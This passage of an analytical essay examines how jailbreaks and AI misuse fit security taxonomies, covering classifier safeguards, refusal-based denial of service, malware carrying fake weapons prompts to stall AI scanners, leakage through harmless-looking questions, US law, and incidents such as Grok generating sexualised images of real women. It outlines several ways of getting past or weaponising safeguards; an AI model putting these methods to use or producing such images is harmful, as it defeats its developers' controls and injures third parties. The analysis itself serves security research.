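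These rates are close to the invented ones, but the refusal figure comes from a sample of 5,000 conversations and represents only about 19 extra refusals. The 95% is a share of attempts that the researchers assembled themselves, partly from known techniques, and a patient attacker might do better.

The prototype's test also produced two awkward cases for the classifier version of this view. The most successful participants mostly reworded questions until they looked innocent, or drew out very long answers that scored well with the automated grader. Sharma and colleagues thought many of these answers were much less useful than their scores suggested. Whether the safeguard had made a false negative therefore depended on the grader, so the problem of deciding the true label now arose in the test rather than in the safeguard.

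In the other case, a participant appeared to have found a universal jailbreak. The output classifier had flagged the harmful replies, but a fault in the surrounding software let through up to 128 more tokens after the flag, so forbidden text got out. The 2010 wording defines integrity attacks by false negatives, and the classifier produced none here. Exploiting the fault would therefore not be an integrity attack under that wording, though any developer would want to count it as one.

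*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) improved the design after further testing showed that attackers could disguise a reply so that it looked harmless when classified without the request. It replaced the two classifiers with an "exchange classifier", which evaluates the reply together with the request. This was harder to evade but used 50% more compute. The researchers then added a classifier that needs less compute, checks every exchange and passes only suspicious ones to the stronger classifier. In the final system, a "probe" does this first check. It is a small calculation on the guarded model's internal activity and adds almost no compute.

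They again paid people to attack each system, this time with eight target questions. They called an attack high-risk if it got answers to more than five of the eight that were at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's answers.

| System | High-risk attacks found | Computing cost, with the previous design at 100 | Refusals on real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 100 | 0.073% |
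| Exchange classifier | 2 in 226,000 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 in 569,000 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Final system with probe | 1 in 198,000 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

Cost and refusals both fell by a large and clear margin, with refusals down from the 0.38 points of 2025. Part of the drop in refusals came before the new design, since the older design in this comparison had a stricter limit on false alarms. The gain in robustness from the last step is much less certain. If the final system had been no more robust than the two-stage cascade, testers would have expected to find about 1.7 high-risk attacks in 198,000 attempts, so finding one is little evidence of improvement. Expert testers outside the bounty programme also found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage cascade, though with considerable effort and automated tools.

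In the invented example, forbidden requests made up 0.1% of traffic and the safeguard caught 95% of them, so it would have to refuse at least 0.095% of traffic. The final system refused 0.05%. Either requests for help with such weapons make up less than 0.1% of traffic, which seems likely, or the system misses many of them.

This work is the best evidence for the classifier version. The researchers treated jailbreaks and over-refusals as two errors of one classifier, and used this approach to make the safeguard much cheaper and less intrusive. However, they chose a subject where a developer can list fairly precisely what is forbidden. Such a list would be harder to write for insults, because the same sentence may be abuse or a joke between friends.

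### Using refusals to deny service

If jailbreaks are a safeguard's false negatives, attackers should also be able to exploit its false positives. Zhang and colleagues tested this idea. In their main scenario, the attacker tampers with the template that a user's software wraps around each request, perhaps by altering a configuration file. They found that about 30 characters of seemingly innocent text could make Llama Guard 3, a widely available filter model, block over 97% of users' requests. In another experiment, they used 20 corrupt training examples to make a ChatGPT model refuse 78% of requests.

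The attacker needs access to the user's software or the model's training, and someone with that much access could do other damage. Zhang and colleagues reply that repeated refusals are less conspicuous than a crash. *A Survey of Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) lists their attack under denial of service, where it would also fall in the 2010 scheme.

Other attacks need less access. In *Hoist with His Own Petard* (2025), the attacker plants text in a collection of documents that a model consults, and the model then refuses other people's questions. In *Beyond Explicit Refusals* (2026), the planted documents instead lead to polite, heavily qualified replies that never answer the question. These replies are harder to notice than refusals and harder to describe in the classifier version, because the safeguard has blocked nothing but the user still gets no answer.

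Malware authors have also started to use refusals. Ferreira (2026), in *Hades malware campaign tricks AI scanners with fake nuclear weapon prompts*, reported in June that malicious code was carrying fake requests for weapons so that AI scanners would stop before they reached the harmful part. In August, Markovic (2026), in *Russian hackers plant nuclear weapon prompt in malware*, described a similar attempt by Russian hackers. The security company ESET, in *GuardBreaker*, points out that a scanner's refusal to help build a nuclear weapon could benefit the attacker. The practice is common enough that Fetterman (2026), in *Ignore all instructions and read this blog*, surveys it under the name "AI-analysis evasion".

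The classifier version explains this trick well. The safeguard raises a false alarm, because the person scanning the file never asked for a weapon. If the scanner then stops and somebody trusts the file, the malware scan has produced a false negative. The attacker denies a service to carry out the oldest kind of integrity attack, getting a malicious program past a defence. A separate misuse goal would add nothing to this explanation, because the attacker does not want weapons instructions, even though the planted text looks like a request for forbidden content.

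Refusals can also deny service when no classifier has made a mistake. Frichette's *Claude Magic String Denial of Service* describes a string that Anthropic had documented so that developers could test how their software handled a refusal. Anyone who planted the string in material that Claude would read could trigger the refusal for someone else. Anthropic had changed this by May 2026. The string worked as designed, so it denied service without a false positive, much like the flooded inbox of 2010.

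### A specification as the standard

The specification version, which does not depend on finding a classifier, appears in *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a review of 120 studies on the security of models sold as online services. The review defines "behavioral integrity" as the model's following the provider's policy and the order of priority between developer and user instructions. Its examples of violations are jailbreaks, prompt injection and fine-tuning that makes a model harmful. Another survey, *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), gives a reason for this wider standard: jailbreaks override a model's policy constraints "rather than merely inducing prediction errors".

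Zhou and colleagues also answer the objection that a jailbreaker reaches no asset. They list behaviour as an asset, alongside the model's weights and users' data, and define it as the set of policies the model should follow, including those on refusal. A jailbreaker makes the model comply with requests that the provider promised it would refuse.

Security already protects things that nobody can steal, such as the accuracy of a bank's records. Someone who secretly alters a record harms the bank even if no money moves. Treating intended behaviour as an asset therefore has a precedent, though it may look like a trick because any requirement could be called an asset. The comparison is imperfect, because an altered record stays wrong until someone corrects it, whereas the provider of a jailbroken chatbot loses control over one conversation and the chatbot serves the next customer as before.

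A specification also makes the developer the final judge of a jailbreak's true label, because the standard is the developer's own. This works best when the developer has written the standard down in advance, as Sharma and colleagues did for chemical weapons. A model's trained tendency to refuse is a poor substitute for a written standard, because a developer who consults it afterwards can hardly tell a violation from a gap in the training.

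The specification must also rank its requirements. Developers want a model to follow users' instructions but refuse some of them, so a model that complies with a forbidden request follows one part of its specification and breaks another. It violates the specification as a whole only if refusal takes priority. The order of priority in Zhou and colleagues' definition provides part of this ranking, but it covers only the sources of instructions and does not specify how much helpfulness a developer should give up for safety.

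### Objections to the specification version

Critics can object that this definition makes every unwanted output an integrity violation, since a model that invents a legal case or writes a dull poem has also departed from what its developer intended. A defender of the specification version can use the word "forced" to exclude most such cases, just as NIST excludes from its taxonomy failures that occur without an adversary, such as plain inaccuracy.

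The problem is more serious for deliberate attacks. A model that reveals a stranger's telephone number has departed from its specification, and so has one that refuses harmless questions because of a planted document, so integrity would include privacy and availability. The 2016 definition already came close to this, since Papernot and colleagues described availability attacks as induced behaviour that prevents access to a system or its outputs. We could keep the categories separate by using the more specific label whenever one applies, so that integrity covers only what the other two goals do not. But defining integrity as whatever remains gives a defender little guidance on what to protect.

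The category would also be very large. Behavioural integrity accounts for 44.2% of the studies that Zhou and colleagues reviewed, and its real share is probably higher because they included only a representative selection of work on it. The best reply to this objection is their own practice of classifying adversaries separately from goals. They distinguish, among others, a user who only sends requests, a customer who retrains the model and an outsider who plants content. A jailbreak is then a violation of behavioural integrity by a user, and an indirect prompt injection is usually the same violation by an outsider. Labelling both the goal and the adversary preserves the distinction that NIST makes with a fourth goal, and also covers harmful fine-tuning, which NIST's index omits.

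Some researchers still use integrity in a narrower sense that excludes many jailbreaks. *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks* (2024) describes integrity violations as attacks on the accuracy and reliability of a model's outputs. A model that gives correct instructions for a weapon is still accurate. Jailbreaks do often reduce accuracy. Cunningham and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4 correctly answered 74.2% of a set of difficult science questions in normal use, but 49% under one attack and 32.3% under another. Unlike an attacker who makes a car misread a sign, however, someone seeking weapons instructions wants the output to be correct, so the jailbreaks most useful to that attacker are the ones that violate integrity least under this definition.

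A further objection is that this view does not cover models whose developers forbid nothing. *SoK: Robustness in Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) defines a jailbreak as a transformation of a harmful prompt that a safety-aligned model would normally refuse, so there is nothing to jailbreak if the model would not have refused. According to Zhou and colleagues, an earlier study of underground markets found 212 malicious services that either jailbroke public models or used uncensored ones. A customer might buy the same phishing email from a service of each kind, but only the service that jailbroke a model would have committed an integrity violation.

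Defenders of this view can answer that NIST's misuse enablement has the same gap. The objection therefore gives a reason to prefer the 2024 version of the fourth goal, which did not depend on a safeguard, but not the 2025 version. Defenders could also close the gap by measuring models against an external standard, such as a law that forbids all developers to provide certain help. But they would then have to give up the idea that integrity means doing what the developer intended, because a developer who deliberately sold an unrestricted model would violate the standard without any attack.

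Classifying a jailbreak as an integrity violation also does not show who was hurt. The usual reply is that integrity has always described how a system fails, and that a separate list of adversaries can distinguish an outsider who deceives a user from a user who gets the model to write a page of insults about a former colleague. The list can make that distinction, but the colleague is neither the adversary nor the model's owner, so neither the integrity label nor the adversary label refers to them.

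## The view that eliciting forbidden content is unauthorised access or use

Confidentiality, another member of the triad, can also be stretched to cover jailbreaks. In this wider sense, a jailbreaker violates confidentiality by taking something from the model that the developer hasn't permitted them to have, even if it includes nobody's private data. The jailbreak is a kind of leak if they take knowledge, such as how to make a poison, and more like trespass if they use an ability that the developer has restricted.

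### Unauthorised use in 1975

Counting unauthorised use as a breach of confidentiality predates adversarial machine learning. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder (1975) sorted security violations into unauthorised release of information, unauthorised modification and unauthorised denial of use, which correspond to confidentiality, integrity and availability. They placed "unauthorized use of a proprietary program" under release, although someone can run a program without reading its code. They gave no reason, but perhaps they thought of a program as stored information and of running it as a way to take advantage of that information.

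A hosted language model is a proprietary program, so a jailbreak might belong in the same category. Saltzer and Schroeder used "unauthorized" to mean contrary to the wishes of the person who controls the information. They warned that the intruder "may be an otherwise legitimate user". In their example, an airline's booking system lets a reservations agent book and cancel seats, but the airline might not want the agent to print the passenger list. An agent who prints it anyway commits a violation despite having an account.

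Jailbreaks fit this scheme more easily than they fit the Berkeley group's definitions. But the comparison with the agent is imperfect because the passenger list, unlike a page of insults, exists before anyone asks for it and contains facts about particular people.

Chatbots also depart from Saltzer and Schroeder's design principle of "fail-safe defaults", which is that a system should deny access unless it has a reason to allow it. A general-purpose chatbot is useful because it answers unless it detects a reason to refuse. But this means nobody has listed what each user may access, which makes it harder to say when a user has exceeded their authority.

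### Attacks that break no access rule

Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues (2019), in *Failure Modes in Machine Learning*, asked whether attacks on machine learning violate the traditional technological notion of access or authorisation. They considered eleven deliberate attacks and answered yes for four, such as tampering with a model that other people will download. They answered no for the other seven, because the attacker needs no special privileges and sends queries as a legitimate user would.

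Three of those seven are attacks on confidentiality. In model stealing, for example, an attacker reconstructs a company's model from its answers to ordinary queries. So confidentiality can fail even when nobody has broken an access rule.

The attack on Siva Kumar and colleagues' list that most resembles a jailbreak is "reprogramming", which makes a system do a task its creator did not intend. Researchers had made an image classifier count squares, and they imagined an attacker using an online photo service to solve the CAPTCHAs that stop automated programs from opening accounts. Siva Kumar and colleagues found no access violation in reprogramming and classed it under integrity and availability rather than confidentiality.

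This counts against the access view, though not decisively. They explicitly used a traditional test and hedged their answers with "it feels like". The image classifier also had no rule against counting squares, whereas a chatbot's developer has tried to stop the jailbreaker.

### Learning a secret from permitted answers

The case for treating forbidden content as leaked information comes mainly from researchers at Toronto and Oxford. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, argued that controlling what a model tells its users is a security problem that better classifiers alone cannot solve. They defined censorship as a function that leaves a text unchanged if it is permitted and otherwise replaces it with a permitted text, such as a refusal.

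They then proved that a censor cannot reliably judge a model's output by its meaning. A coded text means the same as the original to anyone who can decode it, so a censor that forbids the original must forbid the coded version too. If the model can apply any reversible code a user describes, and the censor doesn't know which codes the user can read, any harmless-looking output might be a forbidden text in code. The only consistent policies are then to permit everything or nothing.

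The proof concerns a censor that must never be wrong and sees only the output. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledged that the proof does not strictly apply to a censor that also reads the request, as Anthropic's exchange classifier does. They also left out methods that examine a model's internal activity, as Anthropic's probe does.

The problem raised by their other argument is harder for such systems to avoid. A user can collect permitted pieces in separate conversations and assemble them into something forbidden, and a filter that checks one conversation at a time will miss the combined result. Glukhov and colleagues conceded that the need to know how the pieces fit together is a real limit on the user. They recommended adapting older security methods, including access controls and user monitoring.

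Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, developed this argument into a way of measuring leaks. They distinguished "security adversaries", who try to force a forbidden output and either succeed or fail, from "inferential adversaries", who try to learn a forbidden fact and may do so gradually. They put jailbreakers in the first group. For an inferential adversary, let p₀ be the probability the adversary gives to the correct answer before questioning the model, and p₁ the probability afterwards. The leakage is

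p₁ × log(p₁ / p₀).

Suppose a bakery's chatbot must not reveal the secret spice in its biscuits. A rival baker thinks that cardamom, mace, black pepper and aniseed are equally likely, so p₀ is 0.25. The rival asks whether the biscuits taste hot, whether they suit people who dislike liquorice, and what would go well with them. The answers never include the word "cardamom", so a filter that searched for it would miss them, but they leave the rival 90% sure, correctly, that the spice is cardamom. With natural logarithms, the leakage is 0.9 × log(0.9 / 0.25), or about 1.15, compared with 1.39 if the rival had become certain.

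Multiplying by p₁ gives more weight to cases where the adversary ends up confident. A rise from 0.1 to 0.9 and a rise from 0.001 to 0.009 both multiply the probability by nine, but the leakage is 1.98 for the first and 0.02 for the second.

The main theorem in the 2024 paper shows what it costs to limit leakage. If a defence keeps the expected leakage from one exchange below ε for every adversary under consideration, then what an honest user can learn from that exchange is at most

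ε + min(H + I).

H is the uncertainty about the honest user's question that would remain for someone who knew the answer to the forbidden one. I is the information the exchange gives the adversary in favour of permitted answers, such as the wrong spices. The minimum is over all forbidden questions and adversaries. If a customer with an allergy needs to know the same spice as the rival, H is zero. The customer, like the rival, can then learn no more than ε unless the reply pushes the rival towards a wrong spice.

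Glukhov and colleagues also described a simple defence that achieves such a limit by giving the real reply only some of the time and an uninformative one otherwise. If the most revealing exchange would leak 1.15 on average and the bakery sets ε at 0.115, the chatbot can give a real reply one time in ten, and honest users get a tenth of the usual benefit. Leakage adds up over several questions, so to keep the total for ten questions within 0.115, the chatbot could give a real reply only one time in a hundred, even if combining the replies revealed nothing extra.

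They tested the idea on multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology and chemistry. A small model used either related, harmless-looking questions or a standard automated jailbreak to get the answers from a larger, filtered model. With one of the two small models, the harmless-looking questions produced an average leakage of 0.95 in biology, compared with 0.43 for the jailbreak, and set off the filter less often. In chemistry, that model's difference (0.48 against 0.32) could be due to chance. With the other small model, the harmless-looking questions did clearly better in both subjects. So a defence that stops every jailbreak may still let a patient user learn the protected information through harmless-looking questions.

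### When the secret is in the library

One objection to calling this a breach of confidentiality is that the content is often public, like the facts in a chemistry textbook, rather than secret, like the bakery's. The leakage measure partly answers this objection because it depends on what the user knew beforehand, not on who else knows the answer. A user who learns a published fact from a chatbot has still gained information, while an expert who already knew it has not.

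This reply preserves the mathematics but changes the purpose of confidentiality. Glukhov and colleagues compare their approach to differential privacy, which researchers developed after finding that combinations of seemingly anonymous facts could identify people. The comparison is good for the method, but differential privacy protects the people in a database, and there is no such person behind a published method for making a poison. The developer wants to withhold that method because of what someone might do with it, and controlling the model does not give the developer ownership of the information.

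The measure also works poorly when the user wants a piece of writing rather than a fact. Glukhov and colleagues allow for a set of forbidden answers, such as all texts that contain working malware, so the user need not want one particular text. But when someone asks a chatbot for a page of insults about a former colleague, the page saves them the effort of writing it and doesn't resolve any uncertainty.

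Leakage therefore covers a different set of cases from jailbreaking. The rival baker asks only permitted questions and circumvents nothing, so this case would not count as misuse enablement under NIST's 2025 definition. Eliciting the insults requires a jailbreak but leaks almost nothing.

### Jailbreaking as privilege escalation

The other way to extend confidentiality to cover forbidden content is to start with the user's permissions. In computer security, "privilege escalation" means gaining more rights on a system than one's account should have, as when an ordinary user gains an administrator's rights. MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, has listed jailbreaking under both privilege escalation and defence evasion.

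This description fits best when other users have the privilege. For example, a provider might answer detailed questions about poisons from verified hospital toxicologists but refuse the same questions from the public. A member of the public who gets the answers through a jailbreak has done much the same as the airline agent who prints the passenger list. The provider could respond with ordinary access controls, such as better identity checks.

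If the provider lets no user generate abuse, however, there is no higher class of user whose rights the jailbreaker has acquired. We could treat the developer as the privileged party, since it can run the model without safeguards, but then "privilege escalation" means only that the user got something the developer had forbidden.

### Prompts and the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act

American lawyers face a similar question under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, which makes it an offence to obtain information by accessing a computer without authorisation or by exceeding authorised access. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court narrowed the meaning of exceeding authorised access. Nathan Van Buren, a Georgia police sergeant, had searched a police database to sell what he found. As the American Constitution Society's *The Computer Fraud and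 Abuse Act After Van Buren* recounts, the Court ruled 6–3 that his improper purpose did not make his access unauthorised, because he was entitled to use the database. The Court asked whether the "gates" were up or down, meaning whether the user was allowed into that part of the computer.

Albert, Penney and Siva Kumar (2024), in *Ignore Safety Directions. Violate the CFAA?*, applied this test to language models. Someone with no right to use the model would almost certainly be liable for extracting information from it. For a user with an account, liability depends on whether a model has separate "areas", as a computer has folders. Some passages in *Van Buren* suggest that a person must enter a forbidden area. A jailbreaker types into the same box as everyone else, which Albert and colleagues compared to a thief standing outside a closed door and tricking someone inside into revealing a secret.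 Other passages suggest that obtaining off-limits information is enough, however the person gets it. Albert and colleagues concluded that there is a reasonable but uncertain case for liability.

Kilovaty (2024) argues more confidently, in *When Manipulating AI Is a Crime*, that a safeguard is a restriction in code, so intentionally bypassing it is access without authorisation. In his view, it makes little difference whether the information was already stored or the model generated it on request. He compares jailbreaks to SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into an ordinary input field to reach restricted records. The comparison is strongest when a jailbreak extracts confidential data, and weaker when it produces insults, because no restricted records are involved.

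Kilovaty also attributes to the legal scholar Orin Kerr the view that bypassing code is a crime only if the code is a "real barrier" and not a "speed bump". This distinction is hard to apply to a trained tendency to refuse, which may stop a request in one wording but not in another. Kilovaty suggests that courts may need to consider the user's intent and the nature of the content instead. That may be sensible, but it gives up much of the access theory, because the offence would then depend on what the user made as well as on what they bypassed.

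The Act has a separate offence of causing damage, which it defines as impairing the "integrity or availability" of data or a system. According to Albert and colleagues, courts have generally held that merely disclosing information is not damage, so a prompt that only retrieves information is unlikely to qualify. The access offence is therefore the more likely charge against a jailbreaker who does nothing else.

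### The user who is allowed to be there

The objection that a chatbot user already has authorisation is stronger in law than in security. According to the law firm Proskauer, US Justice Department policy is not to prosecute someone for exceeding authorised access solely because they broke the terms of service of a website open to the public. Breaking a written ban on asking for malware would therefore not be enough for a prosecution, but bypassing a technical safeguard might be, if a court accepted the safeguard as a barrier to access.

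Companies have sometimes used the term "hacking" more freely. Albert and colleagues note that, in a 2024 court filing, OpenAI complained that the *New York Times* had "hacked" ChatGPT with deceptive prompts that violated its terms of use.

One reply to the objection comes from Kerr's *Norms of Computer Trespass* (2016), which holds that authorisation depends on shared understandings of which kinds of access are intrusions. A shop is open to customers, but they know not to walk into the stockroom, even if the door is unlocked. People may come to see some jailbreaks as similar intrusions. At present, such an understanding seems more likely for extracting another person's data than for getting a chatbot to swear.

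Security specialists also don't have to adopt the legal definition. A caller who tricks a receptionist into reading out a patient's file has breached confidentiality, whether or not the caller has committed a computer crime. The law can also miss attacks that the triad classifies easily. Cornell Policy Review's *Ignore Prior Instructions* argues that, on a strict reading of *Van Buren*, an indirect prompt injection can succeed without anyone exceeding their authorised access. A gap in the Act is therefore poor evidence that the triad needs another category. However, the access view still fits many jailbreaks less well than it fits the receptionist example, because they reveal nothing that belongs to someone who wanted it kept private.

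### The Copyright Office's decision

Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act seems closer to NIST's 2025 wording, because it prohibits circumventing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works. The US Copyright Office considers exemptions every three years. In the round that ended in October 2024, researchers asked for an exemption for testing the "trustworthiness" of AI systems, including whether they produce biased or sexually explicit content.

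The Office recommended against the exemption. Its head, Shira Perlmutter, found that the researchers' difficulties came from "third-party control of online platforms" and not from section 1201, according to Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout*. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Final Rule Published in Ninth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding* (2024) records that the Librarian of Congress, who makes the final decision, adopted her recommendations in full. IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024) quotes Suzy Wilson of the Copyright Office, who said that the decision was not a statement about the policy behind the research, which "simply is not within the scope of 1201".

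The Office's refusal left open whether jailbreaking is legal. But the Office evidently thought that the researchers' main obstacle was a company's control over its own service, not a lock on a copyrighted work. This gives little support to the view that a chatbot's refusals are that kind of lock.

### Microsoft's case against Storm-2139

Microsoft nevertheless relied on section 1201 four months later, in a lawsuit against a network it calls Storm-2139. The company had filed the case under seal in December 2024 and named several defendants in February 2025, according to Akin Gump's *Microsoft Files Amended Complaint in Case Against Malicious Use of Its Generative AI Services* (2025). These defendants lived in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam. Microsoft said in *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) that the network had altered the company's AI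 services, resold access to them and given buyers instructions for making illicit content, including non-consensual intimate images of celebrities.

Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025) alleges that the defendants used stolen customer credentials to get past its authentication, then circumvented its safety measures to generate thousands of harmful images. Besides section 1201, it invokes the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, trademark and racketeering laws, and Virginia's law on trespass to property. eWeek's *Microsoft Cracks Down on Global Cybercrime Network Exploiting Generative AI* reports that a temporary restraining order and preliminary injunction led to the seizure of a website the network used.

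The stolen credentials make this case a poor test of whether jailbreaking is unauthorised access. Someone who logs in with another customer's key has no authorisation at all, so the gates were down in the sense of *Van Buren*, whatever the defendants then asked for. It is harder to say whether a paying customer who bypassed the same safeguards from their own account would have gained unauthorised access, and Microsoft's complaint does not depend on the answer.

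The complaint separates access from content unusually clearly. Microsoft sued three unidentified users, Does 8 to 10, for gaining unlawful access although they "did not appear to use that access" to make content that broke Microsoft's rules. The access claim against them would be the same if they had only made pictures of an astronaut on a horse, the complaint's example of an innocent request. The claim also belongs to Microsoft, whose computers they used, and not to the celebrities whose images other defendants made.

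## The view that misuse is a separate goal because third parties are harmed

The best argument for treating misuse as a fourth attacker goal is that it can harm people who have never used the model. Integrity, availability and privacy cover what an attacker does to the owner's system. A jailbroken model may answer accurately, leak nothing and serve the next customer as usual, yet still produce content that harms someone else. An account of what Storm-2139 did to Microsoft's systems, for example, would leave out what happened to the celebrities in the images.

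The two-player game of Barreno and colleagues had no role for a harmed third party. NIST's recent material leaves more room for one. In his 2025 slides, Vassilev describes an integrity violation as causing incorrect model output, and separately mentions adversaries who misuse "the operation of the model or its output". Correct instructions for making a poison fit the second description much better than the first.

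### Harm a system suffers and harm it causes

This argument fits a distinction that aircraft and power plant engineers draw between security and safety. *Safety vs. Security?* (Line, Nordland and colleagues, 2006) defines security as the inability of the environment to affect a system in an undesirable way, and safety as the inability of the system to affect its environment in an undesirable way. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) uses the same definitions and calls them classical. A saboteur who breaks into a chemical plant's control room has breached its security. If the plant then releases gas over the town, it has also failed in safety. *Not All Anquan Is the Same* (2026), a proposal on how to translate the two words into Chinese, notes that a security event can become a safety accident in this way.

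Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that nobody can judge a mechanism's safety in isolation, because the hazards are all in its surroundings. America's aviation regulator, for example, certifies aeroplanes, engines and propellers, but assesses software only as part of a particular function in a particular aircraft. Bloomfield and Rushby want AI developers to consider harm to the surroundings whether it begins with a fault inside the system or with a "rogue user". On this account, harm from misuse is a safety matter even if the model has no fault.

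The two traditions also differ in what they count as a failure. Rushby (1993) explains in *Critical System Properties* that a reliability failure is a departure from required behaviour, while a safety failure is any behaviour that creates a hazard. A system that does everything its designers required can therefore still fail on safety. Rushby cites a study of the Voyager and Galileo spacecraft in which testers found 197 faults with potentially significant or catastrophic effects. Three were coding errors, and the other 194 came from the specifications. This counts against the view that a jailbreak violates the integrity of a developer's specification, because that view doesn't cover cases where the specification itself is wrong.

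The words "safety" and "security" do not always mark the distinction. In *The SEMA referential framework*, Piètre-Cambacédès and Chaudet (2010) reviewed existing definitions and found that the meanings of both words vary considerably between contexts. They proposed a grid that makes the differences explicit, and tried it on power grids, nuclear power and telecommunications. SEMA stands for "system versus environment" and "malicious versus accidental". In *Recommendations for Security and Safety Co-engineering*, a literature survey for a European research project, Paul (2016) reports that the framework builds on the work of Line and colleagues, and that its developers later divided safety and security into six narrower concepts.

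| Direction of the harm | Malicious | Accidental |
|---|---|---|
| From the environment to the system | Defence | Robustness |
| Within the system | Self-protection | Reliability |
| From the system to the environment | Safeguards | Containment ability |

Most attacks that the triad describes belong under "defence". Misuse belongs under "safeguards", because someone intends harm and the harm passes from the system to the world outside it. AI developers also call their refusal training and filters safeguards. In the nuclear industry, safeguards are inspections that deter governments from diverting material from civil programmes into weapons. The comparison is good because a reactor can run perfectly while its operators divert the fuel.

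A jailbreak, however, falls in more than one row of the grid, because the prompt first defeats the model's refusal and only then does harm reach people outside the system. In *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security*, Qi, Huang and colleagues (2024) describe this as a causal chain in which the attacker breaks the integrity of the guardrail, a security failure, and any damage that follows is a safety matter. They used the distinction to explain a dispute about whether jailbreaks mattered. Critics had argued that the danger was small because jailbroken models gave naive, impractical answers about bombs. Qi and colleagues replied that a guardrail is a critical property of the system, and that its failure deserves study before models become capable enough to give dangerous answers.

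If this view is right, a jailbreak can be labeled both for the broken guardrail and for the later harm. A defender of the triad could accept this and say that only the broken guardrail is an attack on an AI system. But the harm can also occur when there was no guardrail, and then none of the triad's labels applies.

Paul describes a 1992 paper in which Burns and colleagues distinguished safety from security by the structure of the causes and the degree of harm. A computer system is safety-critical if its failure is enough to cause harm under ordinary conditions. It is security-critical if its failure only creates a weakness that someone else must exploit to cause harm. A medical pump is safety-critical because a fault can give a patient an overdose. A chatbot that writes a fraudulent letter looks more like a security-critical system, because a swindler still has to send the letter. Misuse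 therefore belongs with safety when classified by the direction of harm, but with security when classified by causal structure. This supports treating misuse as a separate category more than it supports assigning it entirely to safety or security.

Singhal (2026) adds in *The Conscience Fallacy* that security is judged by the policy owner's standard and safety by society's, so a system can satisfy its owner's policy and still be unsafe. Singhal takes the definition of safety from the international standard ISO/IEC Guide 51, which defines it as freedom from risk that is not tolerable. Under the standard, designers are also expected to anticipate "reasonably foreseeable misuse" arising from predictable human behaviour. On this account, a system can be unsafe even if the user does not defeat a restriction.

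This view supplies the test that NIST's 2025 definition lacks. The passenger who gets an airline's chatbot to do a child's homework harms nobody, and neither does the customer who gets round a company's ban on discussing its safety record, so neither case would count as misuse. But someone has to decide which risks society will tolerate, which is usually harder than looking up an owner's policy.

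### A parcel company's chatbot

In January 2024, the musician Ashley Beauchamp was trying to trace a missing parcel with the delivery company DPD. When its chatbot could not help, he got it to swear, criticise DPD and write a poem about how useless it was (*DPD error caused chatbot to swear at customer*, BBC News, 2024). His post about the exchange attracted 800,000 views in a day. DPD blamed an error after a system update and immediately disabled the AI part of the service.

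Only the chatbot's owner, DPD, was harmed. Other customers arguably benefited by learning how little the chatbot could do for them. On the third-party view, this was not the fourth kind of attack. It might be an integrity violation, because the chatbot departed from what DPD intended. Under NIST's 2025 definition, it would be misuse enablement if DPD had imposed a technical restriction on swearing and Beauchamp bypassed it. DPD's explanation does not make clear whether any such restriction was working at the time.

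The third-party view would thus make NIST's category smaller. That is sensible if the category is meant to capture harm that the triad misses, but it would classify attacks differently even when they use the same technique. If Beauchamp had used the same prompts to make the chatbot accuse a named driver of stealing the parcel, and had published the accusation, the driver would be a third party and the attack would move to a different category. A tester who wants to know whether the chatbot resists such prompts would have no reason to separate the two cases.

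### Grok's images of real people

Grok is a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI and available on the social network X. In late December 2025 and early January 2026, users replied to photographs of women on X by asking Grok to show the women in bikinis or underwear, and Grok posted the altered pictures publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample of 20,000 images that Grok had produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. Its report, *Grok floods X with sexualized images* (2026), did not separate altered photographs of real people from images generated from text alone, so the number of people harmed is uncertain.

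X first limited image requests to paying users. On 14 January it announced technical measures to stop the Grok account from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing.

The triad of integrity, availability and privacy does not describe this incident well. X stayed online, and Grok did what its users asked. The altered pictures disclosed no secrets, since many of the women had posted the originals themselves and the new parts were invented. The incident harmed the women, who were neither the attackers nor the owners of the system.

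It is harder to say whether the users circumvented anything. xAI's written policy prohibited pornographic depictions of real people, but NIST's 2025 definition requires a technical restriction. Musk wrote on X that Grok would refuse to produce anything illegal, and that "adversarial hacking of Grok prompts" might occasionally cause something unexpected. Such hacking would clearly be misuse enablement, and it may explain some of the images. If Grok refused to show nudity, for instance, someone who asked for transparent swimwear instead was arguably getting round a restriction. But many users got bikini images just by asking for them, and X's announcement in mid-January suggests that nothing had reliably blocked such requests before.

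Suppose two users make the same request about the same photograph, one on 5 January and one on 20 January. Grok complies with the first user's request as asked, while the second user meets the new restriction and rewords the request until Grok complies. The woman in the photograph suffers the same harm both times, but only the second user has committed misuse enablement. Under the third-party view the two cases are alike, and they probably are under NIST's 2024 definition of abuse too, because NIST's longer list of examples included sexual and hurtful content. Of the three cases here, this one best supports the third-party view.

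A defender of the 2025 definition could reply that a product that does what its owner permits is a bad product but has not been attacked. This fairly describes what happened to xAI, since the first user did nothing to its system that xAI had tried to prevent, but not what happened to the woman, who was deliberately targeted. Whether the incident belongs in a taxonomy of attacks depends on whether "attack" means an attack on the AI system or an attack on anybody by means of it.

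### Break-ins carried out with Claude

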